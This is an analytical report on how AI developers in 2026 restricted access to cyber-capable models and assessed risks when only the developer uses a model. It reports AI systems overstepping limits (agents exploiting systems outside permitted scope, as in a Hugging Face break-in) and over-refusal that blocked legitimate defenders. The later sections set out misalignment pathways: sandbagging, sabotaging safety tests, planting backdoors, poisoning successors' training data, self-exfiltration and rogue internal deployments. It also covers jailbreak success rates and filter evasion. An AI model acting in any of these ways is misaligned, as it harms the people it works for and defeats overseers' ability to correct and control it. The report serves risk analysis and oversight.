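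The example is too optimistic in assuming that nobody finds more flaws. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 new ones a week, more than six times as many as maintainers patched. The example also treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If maintainers start with the worst, the first few weeks of a head start are worth much more than the last few. An attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, so reducing the number from 1,000 to 220 does not make a system 78% safer.

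Withholding a model can help even after a rival releases an equally capable one. If the rival blocks dangerous requests or sells only to approved customers, attackers still face an obstacle. The benefit ends once attackers can use an equally capable model without effective safeguards. This is most certain to happen if a developer releases such a model with open weights, which anyone can download, because users can then remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

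### Was the danger exaggerated?

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He thought journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail. The security company VulnCheck searched for those results in the main public catalogue of software flaws and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing.

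The public record was understandably small at first, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints, of documents it was keeping private, so that outsiders could later check that it had not invented or altered its findings. By November, the flaws it had found had received 733 public identifiers. Outside firms had examined 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had hired these firms, but maintainers could check the reports themselves.

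Other testers also found a real advance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW, which tests companies' security by attacking their systems, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

Schneier's point about other models was better supported. Two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), he had cited the British AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that could do as well with more help from its user. Some of Anthropic's finds were also not new. VulnCheck later noted that several patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, and that a company called AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well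 before Anthropic reported it. Open models were improving too. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched leading American models in two outside evaluations, which covered security investigations and finding flaws.

If attackers can already find the same flaws with other models, withholding one model protects less software than the total number of flaws suggests. Anthropic's May update acknowledges that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. But attackers also need exploits, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on those in April, by about seven months on Epoch AI's estimate. The gap was still visible among open models in July, when the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese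 company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The objection to withholding was therefore weak for exploits in April, but it was already a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely able to find flaws.

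### Motives and fairness

A developer could have other reasons to hold a model back. The announcement brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone might prefer to describe the shortage as caution. Mythos Preview was expensive. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

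Anthropic's publications don't rule out a mixture of motives, but its conduct fits the security explanation reasonably well. A company that was only short of computing power could have raised the price or limited how much each customer used. Anthropic instead offered up to $100 million of free use, restricted it to defensive work, and in June invited about 150 more organisations. It also said the safeguards would have to change before a general release, and later released a model of this class with safeguards.

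If the flaws are real and the model can exploit them, a head start helps defenders even if withholding the model also helps Anthropic's sales. Motive matters more in deciding when to stop withholding it, because a company that gains from exclusivity has a reason to continue after the security benefit has ended. This is a good argument for having someone outside the company check the decision.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because about 50 organisations got the model at first, while hospitals, small companies and volunteer projects faced the same attackers without it. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* predicted that the most likely result would be a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders.

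Anthropic replies that the partners maintain software that many others depend on. When they fix a browser or an operating system, a small company that installs the update gets the same protection without using the model. This doesn't help with programs that an organisation wrote for itself. Giving everyone the model would have let outsiders check their own programs, but it would have given it to attackers too, and small teams are often the slowest to repair what they find. Limited access was probably better for most of those left out, but only while attackers lacked an equally capable model. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools.

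### How soon others caught up

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027), and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Much of what Anthropic predicted had already happened by 2 December 2026.

OpenAI had caught up before Anthropic made the forecast. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the British institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, it was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network. However, the institute compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and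 the public version of GPT-5.5 came with safeguards. Its release therefore reduced the value of withholding Mythos Preview but did not eliminate it.

The more serious change came in August with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then released them. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

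*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a cheap rival as dangerous, but others reached similar conclusions about the model's strength. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

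Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives a less favourable estimate of GLM-5.3. It places the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be slightly before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was therefore about equal to Mythos Preview at building exploits and may have been somewhat weaker overall.

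Anthropic's forecast was too cautious about the most important danger, because an open-weight model of roughly this strength, with weak safeguards, appeared less than three months later. The word "many" is harder to defend, since published tests clearly support it only for OpenAI and, at least for exploits, Z.ai. Kimi K3 finished the simulated company network in one of ten attempts but was well behind in building exploits. The forecast could still come true in full by June 2027.

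Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of 17 to 21 weeks, counted from its announcement, over attackers using an open-weight model. At the illustrative rate of 30 patches a week, 370 to 490 of the 1,000 flaws would still have been unpatched when GLM-5.3 arrived. Developers should probably expect similar gaps in future. In July, before GLM-5.3, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It described this lag as preparation time for defenders.

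Some writers conclude that withholding models is a distraction. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers gain more from an open model they can run privately and without guardrails than from a stronger one they can't get. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on better security. This view is largely right about Mythos Preview after August, but less convincing about stronger models. In similar but not identical tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 only three of 13. A developer with a new model at or beyond Astra's level can still give defenders a few months by withholding it, provided they use the time to install patches and the developer can handle the drawbacks of keeping the model to itself.

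## Choosing who outside the company gets access

A developer that will not sell a model to everyone can still share it with some outsiders. In 2026 developers gave models to closed groups of partners and to individual security workers they had vetted, sold public versions that refuse most hacking work, and trained separate models for approved security work. Each approach lets more defenders use the model than internal deployment does, but it also adds a risk of misuse, because outsiders can lose control of their accounts or lie about why they want the model.

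### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic named eleven partners for defensive work with Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic expected the partners to search their own systems for flaws and test those systems with simulated attacks. It asked them to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish its own findings within 90 days. Besides providing free credits, it donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

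A small group is easier to supervise than a large one and can still find many flaws. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported from its own search of open-source software were still unpatched in November. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, did patch one early find, a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

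The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic invited in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

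According to Tech Brew (2026), members of a group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information from an earlier leak. They reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

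Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the leak came through a contractor. A developer that checks an organisation's reputation has still not checked everyone who can log in, and each new organisation brings more employees and suppliers. Damage from leaked access is easier to limit than damage from stolen weights, because a developer that runs the model on its own or a partner's servers can cut off an account once it notices the problem.

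### One model, sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, but the US government soon made it suspend both temporarily. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers, which are automated filters that detect particular kinds of request, including requests about cybersecurity.

When a classifier detects such a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 do not get this fallback by default. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and kept nearly all of its ability in areas that do not trigger the filters. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks like building exploits.

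The filters will make many mistakes, but the fallback makes those mistakes less harmful. Suppose customers send a million requests about security, and a thousand of them come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly catches 1% of the others will flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. If the filter simply refused them, it would turn away more than ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. With the fallback, the legitimate users still get an answer, and the attackers who are caught get only what Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway.

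A week before this release, Anthropic had called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough. With Fable 5, it seems to have avoided the problem by giving up much of the precision. The model's filters detect cybersecurity as a topic, so they don't need to distinguish attackers from defenders. This made a public release possible, but left defenders without special access little benefit from the new model's hacking skill.

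Outside testers, including the British AI Security Institute, tried to break the filters. Anthropic concluded from the overall evidence that doing so was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The fallback makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is, because the model has the same weights as Mythos 5 and someone who defeated the filters completely would have access to Mythos 5's abilities.

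### Astra's public release

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September 2026 but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's access programme for defenders. OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, the more basic of the programme's two tiers.

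For everyone else, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers alongside the model, and looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. If an account seems risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests. When a customer lets Astra use tools, OpenAI also monitors what the model does and can pause or stop a task that appears to go beyond what the customer authorised.

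OpenAI measured the refusal training with jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of those about hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Neither figure describes ordinary use, where few people try to trick the model and the other layers are also working. The comparison also probably overstates Astra's advantage. In the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. As a check, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

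Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests, and a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones. Even so, repeated attempts can improve an attacker's odds, so a developer should measure how a model holds up under them and watch for accounts that keep trying. OpenAI runs a test of this kind, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better on it than earlier models.

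### Vetting the people who ask

Filters that cannot tell a defender from an attacker work better if the developer already knows who the user is. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of special access with three, open to any qualifying applicant, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each level allows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
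|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

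Every tier includes Anthropic's recent Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a model of this class. By October, an independent researcher could apply with a passport, a paid account and a description of their work. Safeguards still block the most dangerous requests at the lower tiers, so deciding which requests each customer may make now matters more than deciding who may use the model.

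Anthropic demands more evidence for more dangerous access. An in-house red team must show that it is skilled, for example through professional certificates or published research. It must also show that its organisation has a real security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for the highest tier must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what the tier below prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

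The two higher tiers require phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, and background checks on staff to guard against stolen accounts. They also limit the number of users, which leaves fewer accounts to steal. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and its clients cannot give the model instructions.

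OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as building a complete attack from several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused, which explains why OpenAI trained a separate version for Daybreak Red. That version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is trained to refuse less and completed 95.0% of the requests.

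A model that rarely refuses offers little protection if a criminal takes over a customer's account. OpenAI checks customers' identities, monitors their use and, since September, has required individual customers to log in with a physical security key. Specialist training also has drawbacks for defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributed the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

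### GPT-6 Cyber and staying within bounds

OpenAI announced its next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026 and rated it Critical for hacking. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers received it at first. These customers face stricter identity and account checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often for high-risk requests.

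The case for such a model is that approved testers need it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra refused them all, even with Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla soon began using the patches OpenAI proposed for them. In Linux, it built working exploits for 948 known or suspected flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

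Approving the customer does not guarantee that the model will do only what the customer asked. A company that hires a red team normally lists the systems the team may attack, and an agent that goes beyond the list could break into a stranger's computer. Customers worried about this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI tested how often its specialist models exploited systems outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. GPT-6 Cyber never did so when tested with the standing instructions that OpenAI uses in practice.

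This is a large improvement, though the figures come from simulations. OpenAI had also trained the model on an exercise that imitated the Hugging Face break-in, so it may behave worse in situations that look different. The true rate could also be above zero despite the score of zero, because a model that strayed once in every 500 jobs would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 1,400 tests. A customer running thousands of jobs should still use an isolated environment and watch what the model does, as OpenAI advises.

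Outside specialists can find problems that general tests miss. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tried GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective equipment. OpenAI adjusted its safeguards after the trial.

### The defenders who are left out

Restrictions on hacking help also affect people who are under attack. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July break-in, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI accepted that its limits on Astra would stop some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, Axios reported.

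Approval in advance would help in an emergency, but some defenders will not have applied and others will not qualify. Under Anthropic's rules, individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and provides evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable ways to detect fake companies, but they also exclude some good new firms. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

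AI companies can give defenders money more easily than they can decide which of them to trust with access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of free credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But credits do not give volunteers more time to fix those flaws. A joint report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop cited in June, warned that organisations were likely to be overwhelmed in the near term as attackers used AI to find flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

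Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires most of them to let it keep their data to check for misuse, and a defender's sessions may contain trade secrets or details of unpatched flaws. In October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI then said they could still opt out of training and it would use the data only to prevent abuse. If defenders don't believe such assurances, some will choose an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

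### Evidence for widening or narrowing access

Restricting a model offers little protection once attackers have an equally good open-weight model. Developers should therefore regularly compare a restricted model with the best open-weight one and relax the limits as the gap closes. A model well ahead of the open ones, such as GPT-6 Cyber, needs tighter limits.

Developers also need to know whether new users will fix the flaws they find. Having more people search volunteer-run software could add to a backlog of reports that maintainers already cannot clear. Organisations that can patch their own code and maintainers who have asked for help are better candidates for access. For this purpose, the number of patches installed is a more useful measure of a programme than the number of flaws found.

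A developer needs to measure both how often outside testers defeat its safeguards when they can try repeatedly and how often the safeguards block verified defenders. A developer that publishes only its refusal rate can improve the figure by refusing nearly everything. If testers rarely succeed but the safeguards often block defenders, the developer can relax the filters for vetted users before relaxing them for the public.

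A developer should narrow access quickly when it finds evidence of stolen accounts, false identities or agents attacking the wrong systems, first for the affected customers and then for everyone if the same weakness exists elsewhere. How quickly it notices these cases matters as much as how many there are. Two weeks of unauthorised use by curious people caused little known harm, but criminals could have caused a great deal with the same access.

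For now the developers judge this evidence themselves, and they have a financial interest in the result. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve customers leniently. Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also review refusals and withdrawals, and check that developers do not approve their most profitable customers too easily.

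## How the risks change when only the developer uses the model

A developer that gives outsiders no access to a model doesn't have to vet customers or filter their requests. But its own staff, contractors and automated systems still use the model, so some risks fall while others remain or grow.

| Risk | If only the developer uses the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Falls almost to zero | The public has no accounts |
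| Misuse through partners' accounts | Falls almost to zero | There are no partners |
| Misaligned action in customers' systems | Falls almost to zero | The model does no work for customers |
| Misuse by staff or contractors | Remains | They already have access |
| Theft of the weights | Remains | The developer still has to store them |
| Versions without safeguards | Remain | Researchers need them for tests |
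| Break-ins to outsiders' systems during tests | Remain | A sandbox can fail |
| Misaligned action inside the developer | May grow | The model may get more work, wider access and less supervision |

A developer's staff would normally use a model even if the company also sold it, so withholding the model does not by itself make it more dangerous to the developer. The risk grows if the company relies on the model more, gives it more access, or neglects safeguards it would have had to build for customers.

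### Staff, thieves and missing safeguards

When only the developer uses a model, the people who still have access include those who know it best. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires security against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and models. In August 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the company was still some way from finishing this and its other planned safeguards.

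Internal use can also lack safeguards that apply to customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these contractors' conversations. Such gaps can be accidental, and Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

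A model's weights can be stolen even if the developer never releases the model. Withholding it may make the weights more attractive to steal, because a criminal group or a foreign government can't pay to use the model instead. But a model with no customers can run on fewer computers, which makes the weights easier to guard.

### What Anthropic assessed in April

Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview covers only misalignment. It considers the risk that a model with powerful affordances inside an organisation will use them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making severe harm more likely later. Anthropic gives priority to acts that would greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half, which would raise a 2% likelihood to 3%. It would consider such an act very serious even if it hurt nobody at the time.

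The danger depends on how the company uses the model. Anthropic considers this kind of harm very unlikely if a model cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely check what it does. The danger is greater if the model works like a senior engineer with very little oversight. In April, Mythos Preview was between these two cases. It did a lot of work as an agent, but Anthropic did not rely on it for any critical part of research without human review or other checks.

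A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so Anthropic assessed the two separately. Evidence about the model's behaviour helps show whether it would try, and evidence about monitoring and security helps show whether it would succeed. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated it riskier than earlier models because it was more capable and worked more independently. Better behaviour may not be enough, then, to keep risk from rising from one model to the next.

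Anthropic then applied both assessments to six risk pathways, which are specific sequences of events by which a model could cause serious harm. All six take place inside Anthropic. Each could create the conditions for a catastrophe, often through a later, more powerful model, though none is a catastrophe in itself.

### Sabotaged safety research

In two of the pathways, the model damages research meant to make its successors safe. One is widespread sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. The model might write faulty code, report false data or spend too long on unpromising ideas. Each failure looks like an ordinary mistake, but together they slow safety research or lead researchers to wrong conclusions. The company then trains a stronger model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have had, and that model causes the harm.

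Sandbagging would have to be frequent to matter, and Anthropic expects its researchers to notice because they pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. On projects that were at least one employee's main priority, the company thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to produce a fundamentally wrong conclusion or to make an experiment take more than four times as long. The estimate of delay isn't very reassuring, because safeguards could fall well behind if safety experiments took three times as long while other research continued at full speed.

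The other pathway is targeted sabotage, which needs only a few well-chosen actions. A model might tamper with the test of a new safeguard so that a failed safeguard appears to work. The developer would then rely on that safeguard for its next model and might discover the error only when that model did something harmful. Targeted sabotage is easier to recognise than sandbagging because anyone who saw one of the acts would know it was wrong. Anthropic believes it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the sabotage reasonably quickly. It expects monitoring to work less well when the model is suggesting hypotheses or interpreting results.

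### Hidden flaws and poisoned training data

A model that writes a company's software could add a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets someone in. A later model with harmful aims could then find it, use it to reach systems that should be closed to it, and do damage there. For this to work, the backdoor would have to be more useful than the accidental flaws already in the code, and much easier for the later model to find than for people. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was more likely to leave a weakness as a side effect of getting past a technical obstacle than to plant one deliberately. The company also reviews security-related code more consistently than early research code.

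Anthropic also uses its models to generate training data, so a model can influence its successor. A misaligned model could write examples that teach the successor to pursue a harmful goal, perhaps only in certain circumstances. If those circumstances never come up in testing, the developer might give the successor important work without knowing about the goal, and the successor could then cause harm when the circumstances arise.

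Too few poisoned examples would probably have no effect, and too many would attract attention. Anthropic rated its data review as only a weak safeguard because its automatic filters covered much, but not all, of the training data. It relied more on having seen essentially no sign that Mythos Preview had such motives. The assessment excludes cases where a successor picks up habits from an earlier model's ordinary output, since the earlier model would have done nothing harmful on purpose.

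These pathways are "long-term" because the damage comes only after the company has trained and used another model, even though the harmful act itself may take minutes. Switching off the first model would not undo the harm, because the false result would still guide research, the backdoor would still be in the code, and the successor would already have learned from the poisoned data. However, the delay gives the developer time to find and repair the problem.

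### Models outside their developer's control

The other two pathways in the April update can cause harm sooner. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its weights to a computer outside the company, then pays for or steals enough computing power to keep running there. It could then do harm without the developer's monitoring or other safeguards. Even if the copy failed to keep itself running, criminals would have another, probably less secure, place to steal the weights from.

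Anthropic thought Mythos Preview would struggle to sustain such an operation without detection. It suggested that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. That argument weakens as models improve. Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's August report, saw no reason to assume that an escape by the company's strongest internal model would be anything other than "quite bad".

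In a persistent rogue internal deployment, the model starts a copy of itself on the company's computers and keeps it running without monitoring. The copy could then sabotage research, alter code or prepare an escape, and it could do more the longer it ran. Anthropic thought that even one successful launch could have serious consequences, and it rated its monitoring and its checks on computer use as weak safeguards against this. The company considered it somewhat plausible that a model would start such a copy just to finish a task, for example to get around a limit on its permissions. It had no evidence that the copy would then cause further harm.

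This pathway applies to other developers too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of rogue deployments that involved Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

### The two pathways that Anthropic left out

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had listed eight pathways. They included the same six, plus two in other organisations:

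- A model working at another large AI developer could sabotage that company's research, with the same consequences for its later models.
- A model working for a major government could distort its decisions, leading officials to choose policies that make a catastrophe more likely.

The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale. Anthropic expected major governments and, in some cases, rival AI developers to use the model. In April, Anthropic judged that keeping Mythos Preview off general sale reduced the risk from outside use so much that it did not need to consider pathways that depended on such use.

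That was a reasonable simplification, but some outside use continued. Google, a leading AI developer, was one of the first partners to receive Mythos Preview. The terms of access limited Google to cybersecurity work, which made sabotage of its AI research unlikely but not impossible. By June, NATO had reportedly received access too, so ignoring the pathway through governments was also becoming harder to justify.

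The April assessment also excluded innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which Anthropic had included in February. The February rating of "very low but not negligible" and the April rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" therefore cover slightly different risks.

After Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, its *Risk Report* (2026) for August again included all eight pathways. The company still considered catastrophic harm from outside use "unlikely compared with internal usage". A reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains that the company thought outside use was probably smaller in volume and more conservative. If Anthropic is right, withholding a model removes only the smaller part of the catastrophic risk from misalignment. But the company acknowledged in February that it knew less about how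 others use its models than about its own use.

### Comparing misuse with misalignment

The number of serious incidents to expect depends on how often someone or something could cause harm, how often they try, and how often they succeed:

*Expected serious incidents = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance it succeeds*

Suppose a model has 10 million public users over a year, and one in 100,000 of them is malicious, or 100 users in total. If 5% of those get past the safeguards, the expected number of serious incidents is five. Suppose also that the developer's staff and systems run a million sessions with the model in the same year, and that the model attempts serious harm in one session per million. If safeguards fail to stop 10% of attempts, the expected number of incidents is 0.1, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of an incident.

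| | Opportunities | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public misuse | 10 million users | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Internal misalignment | 1 million sessions | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, keeping the model inside the developer cuts expected incidents by 98%, from 5.1 to 0.1. The reduction in harm could be much smaller, because a single act of sabotage at an AI developer might affect every model the company trains afterwards. If an internal incident does 50 times as much harm as a case of public misuse, withholding the model halves the expected harm. If it does 1,000 times as much, withholding the model reduces expected harm by only about 5%.

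In August, Anthropic used a similar formula that includes severity. For each type of misalignment, the formula multiplies the chance of it occurring, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure these quantities. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a forecast, but the formula is still useful for working out which assumptions matter most and what would happen if they changed.

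Widening access changes the number of opportunities, and usually the other two terms as well. Suppose each outside user runs ten sessions a year, and the model attempts harm as often in those sessions as it does inside the company. Also suppose a limited-access programme has 10,000 approved users, with the same proportion of malicious people as the public. Because the programme lifts most of the safeguards, 90% of its malicious users succeed.

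| Who uses the model | Expected misuse incidents | Expected misalignment incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0 | 0.1 |
| Developer and 10,000 approved users | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Developer and 10 million public users | 5 | 10.1 |

The small programme adds little risk even with weak safeguards, because it has few users. General availability adds a lot of both kinds of risk, although a misaligned act on a customer's computer will usually do less damage than one inside an AI developer. The example leaves out misuse by staff, so the figure in the first row should be above zero.

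Opportunities can also grow even if the developer never releases the model. If the developer runs ten million internal sessions instead of one million and nothing else changes, the expected number of serious incidents rises from 0.1 to 1 a year. More autonomy could increase the other terms too, because the model would have more chances to run into obstacles and fewer people would be there to notice how it responds.

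The same average can also describe very different dangers. One attempt per million sessions might mean that a rare situation occasionally sets off bad behaviour in an otherwise reliable model. It might instead mean that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the model is consistently misaligned and would attempt harm in one session out of every hundred. In the second case, a million sessions will almost certainly include no attempts, but if the model is misaligned they will include about 10,000. Anthropic distinguishes context-dependent misalignment from pervasive misalignment for much the same reason.

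### Does the focus shift to long-term misalignment?

The emphasis in Anthropic's documents has changed. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in a pilot risk report for the company that its policy had so far applied mainly to deliberate misuse by people, and that the duties concerning a model's own behaviour were meant for more capable future models. The April 2026 update dealt entirely with the model's own behaviour, and mostly with harm that would come later.

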